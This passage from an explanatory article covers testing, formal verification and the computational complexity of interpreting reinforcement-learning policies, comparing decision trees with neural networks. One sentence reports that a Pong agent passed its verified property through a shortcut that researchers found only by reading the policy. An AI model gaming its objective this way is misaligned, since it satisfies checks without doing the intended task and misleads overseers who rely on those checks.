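Lopez-Miguel and colleagues later applied the idea to continuous actions by mirroring ORCAID's rules. The best improvement was 5.0% for balancing a double pendulum and 2.9% for the half-cheetah task, while a robot arm that reaches for a target did not improve.

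Finding no weaknesses proves little. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a policy-testing tool, points out that relations of this kind are necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient. An agent that runs into ghosts equally often in all four directions satisfies the symmetry but still plays badly. The person who specifies the symmetry can also be wrong about the task, as with MountainCar, which looks symmetrical but has a flag only on the right.

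### What a proof adds to reading

Formal verification covers all states in a region at once, whereas reading and testing cover only the cases that someone thinks of or happens to try. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes single-step checks from multi-step checks. A single-step check might determine whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead ever chooses "forward", for any sensor reading within a given margin of error. The verification program either proves that it never does or, with some methods, returns a reading for which it does. A multi-step check, like the one in toy Pong, might determine whether the robot can ever collide with the obstacle. This requires a model of how the environment responds, which is why Bastani and colleagues could not do it for the real Atari game. An agent can pass all its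 single-step checks and still fail, because small errors can add up over a long episode.

A program can also verify a network directly, which is the safest option if the network will still choose the actions, but this can take a lot of computing time. Finding how far the features can shift before the action changes took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's 769-node Pong tree. For a network trained on the same features, Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and did not finish a fifth within an hour. Many newer verifiers exist, but Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate a range that is certain to contain the network's outputs, but the range may be too wide to settle the question.

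A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A proof that the Pong agent beats the standard opponent could have succeeded even though the agent used a shortcut, which the researchers discovered by reading.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares trees and networks by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a single decision. The models it considers have yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. A "sufficient reason" is a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are.

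| Question | Decision tree | Single weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that changes the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs lead to "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

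"Fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the model's size. No known method is fast in every case for the other entries. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems harder still.

The MountainCar tree shows why the second question is easy for trees. At position −0.3 and velocity 0.01, the tree applies three tests and outputs "push left". To check whether "position above −0.4148 and velocity at most 0.01315" is a sufficient reason, a program visits every leaf compatible with these two conditions. All of them lead to "push left", so the first test on the path, whether the car is moving left, is irrelevant here. Even a readable tree can therefore give a longer reason than necessary, and finding the shortest one is hard in general. *No silver bullet*, a reply to the case for interpretable models, argues more broadly in its subtitle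 that such models "must be explained" too. It adds that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model.

Barceló and colleagues' results support the common view that trees are easier to analyse than networks, but they concern worst cases and single decisions and don't measure what people understand. They also measure computing time relative to the size of the model, and a tree that copies a weighted sum exactly can be far larger than the original, as with slanted boundaries. For the policy "go right if at least 11 of 21 yes-or-no features are true", the smallest decision tree has 705,432 leaves, which is too many for a person to read, even though a program could check the tree quickly for its size.
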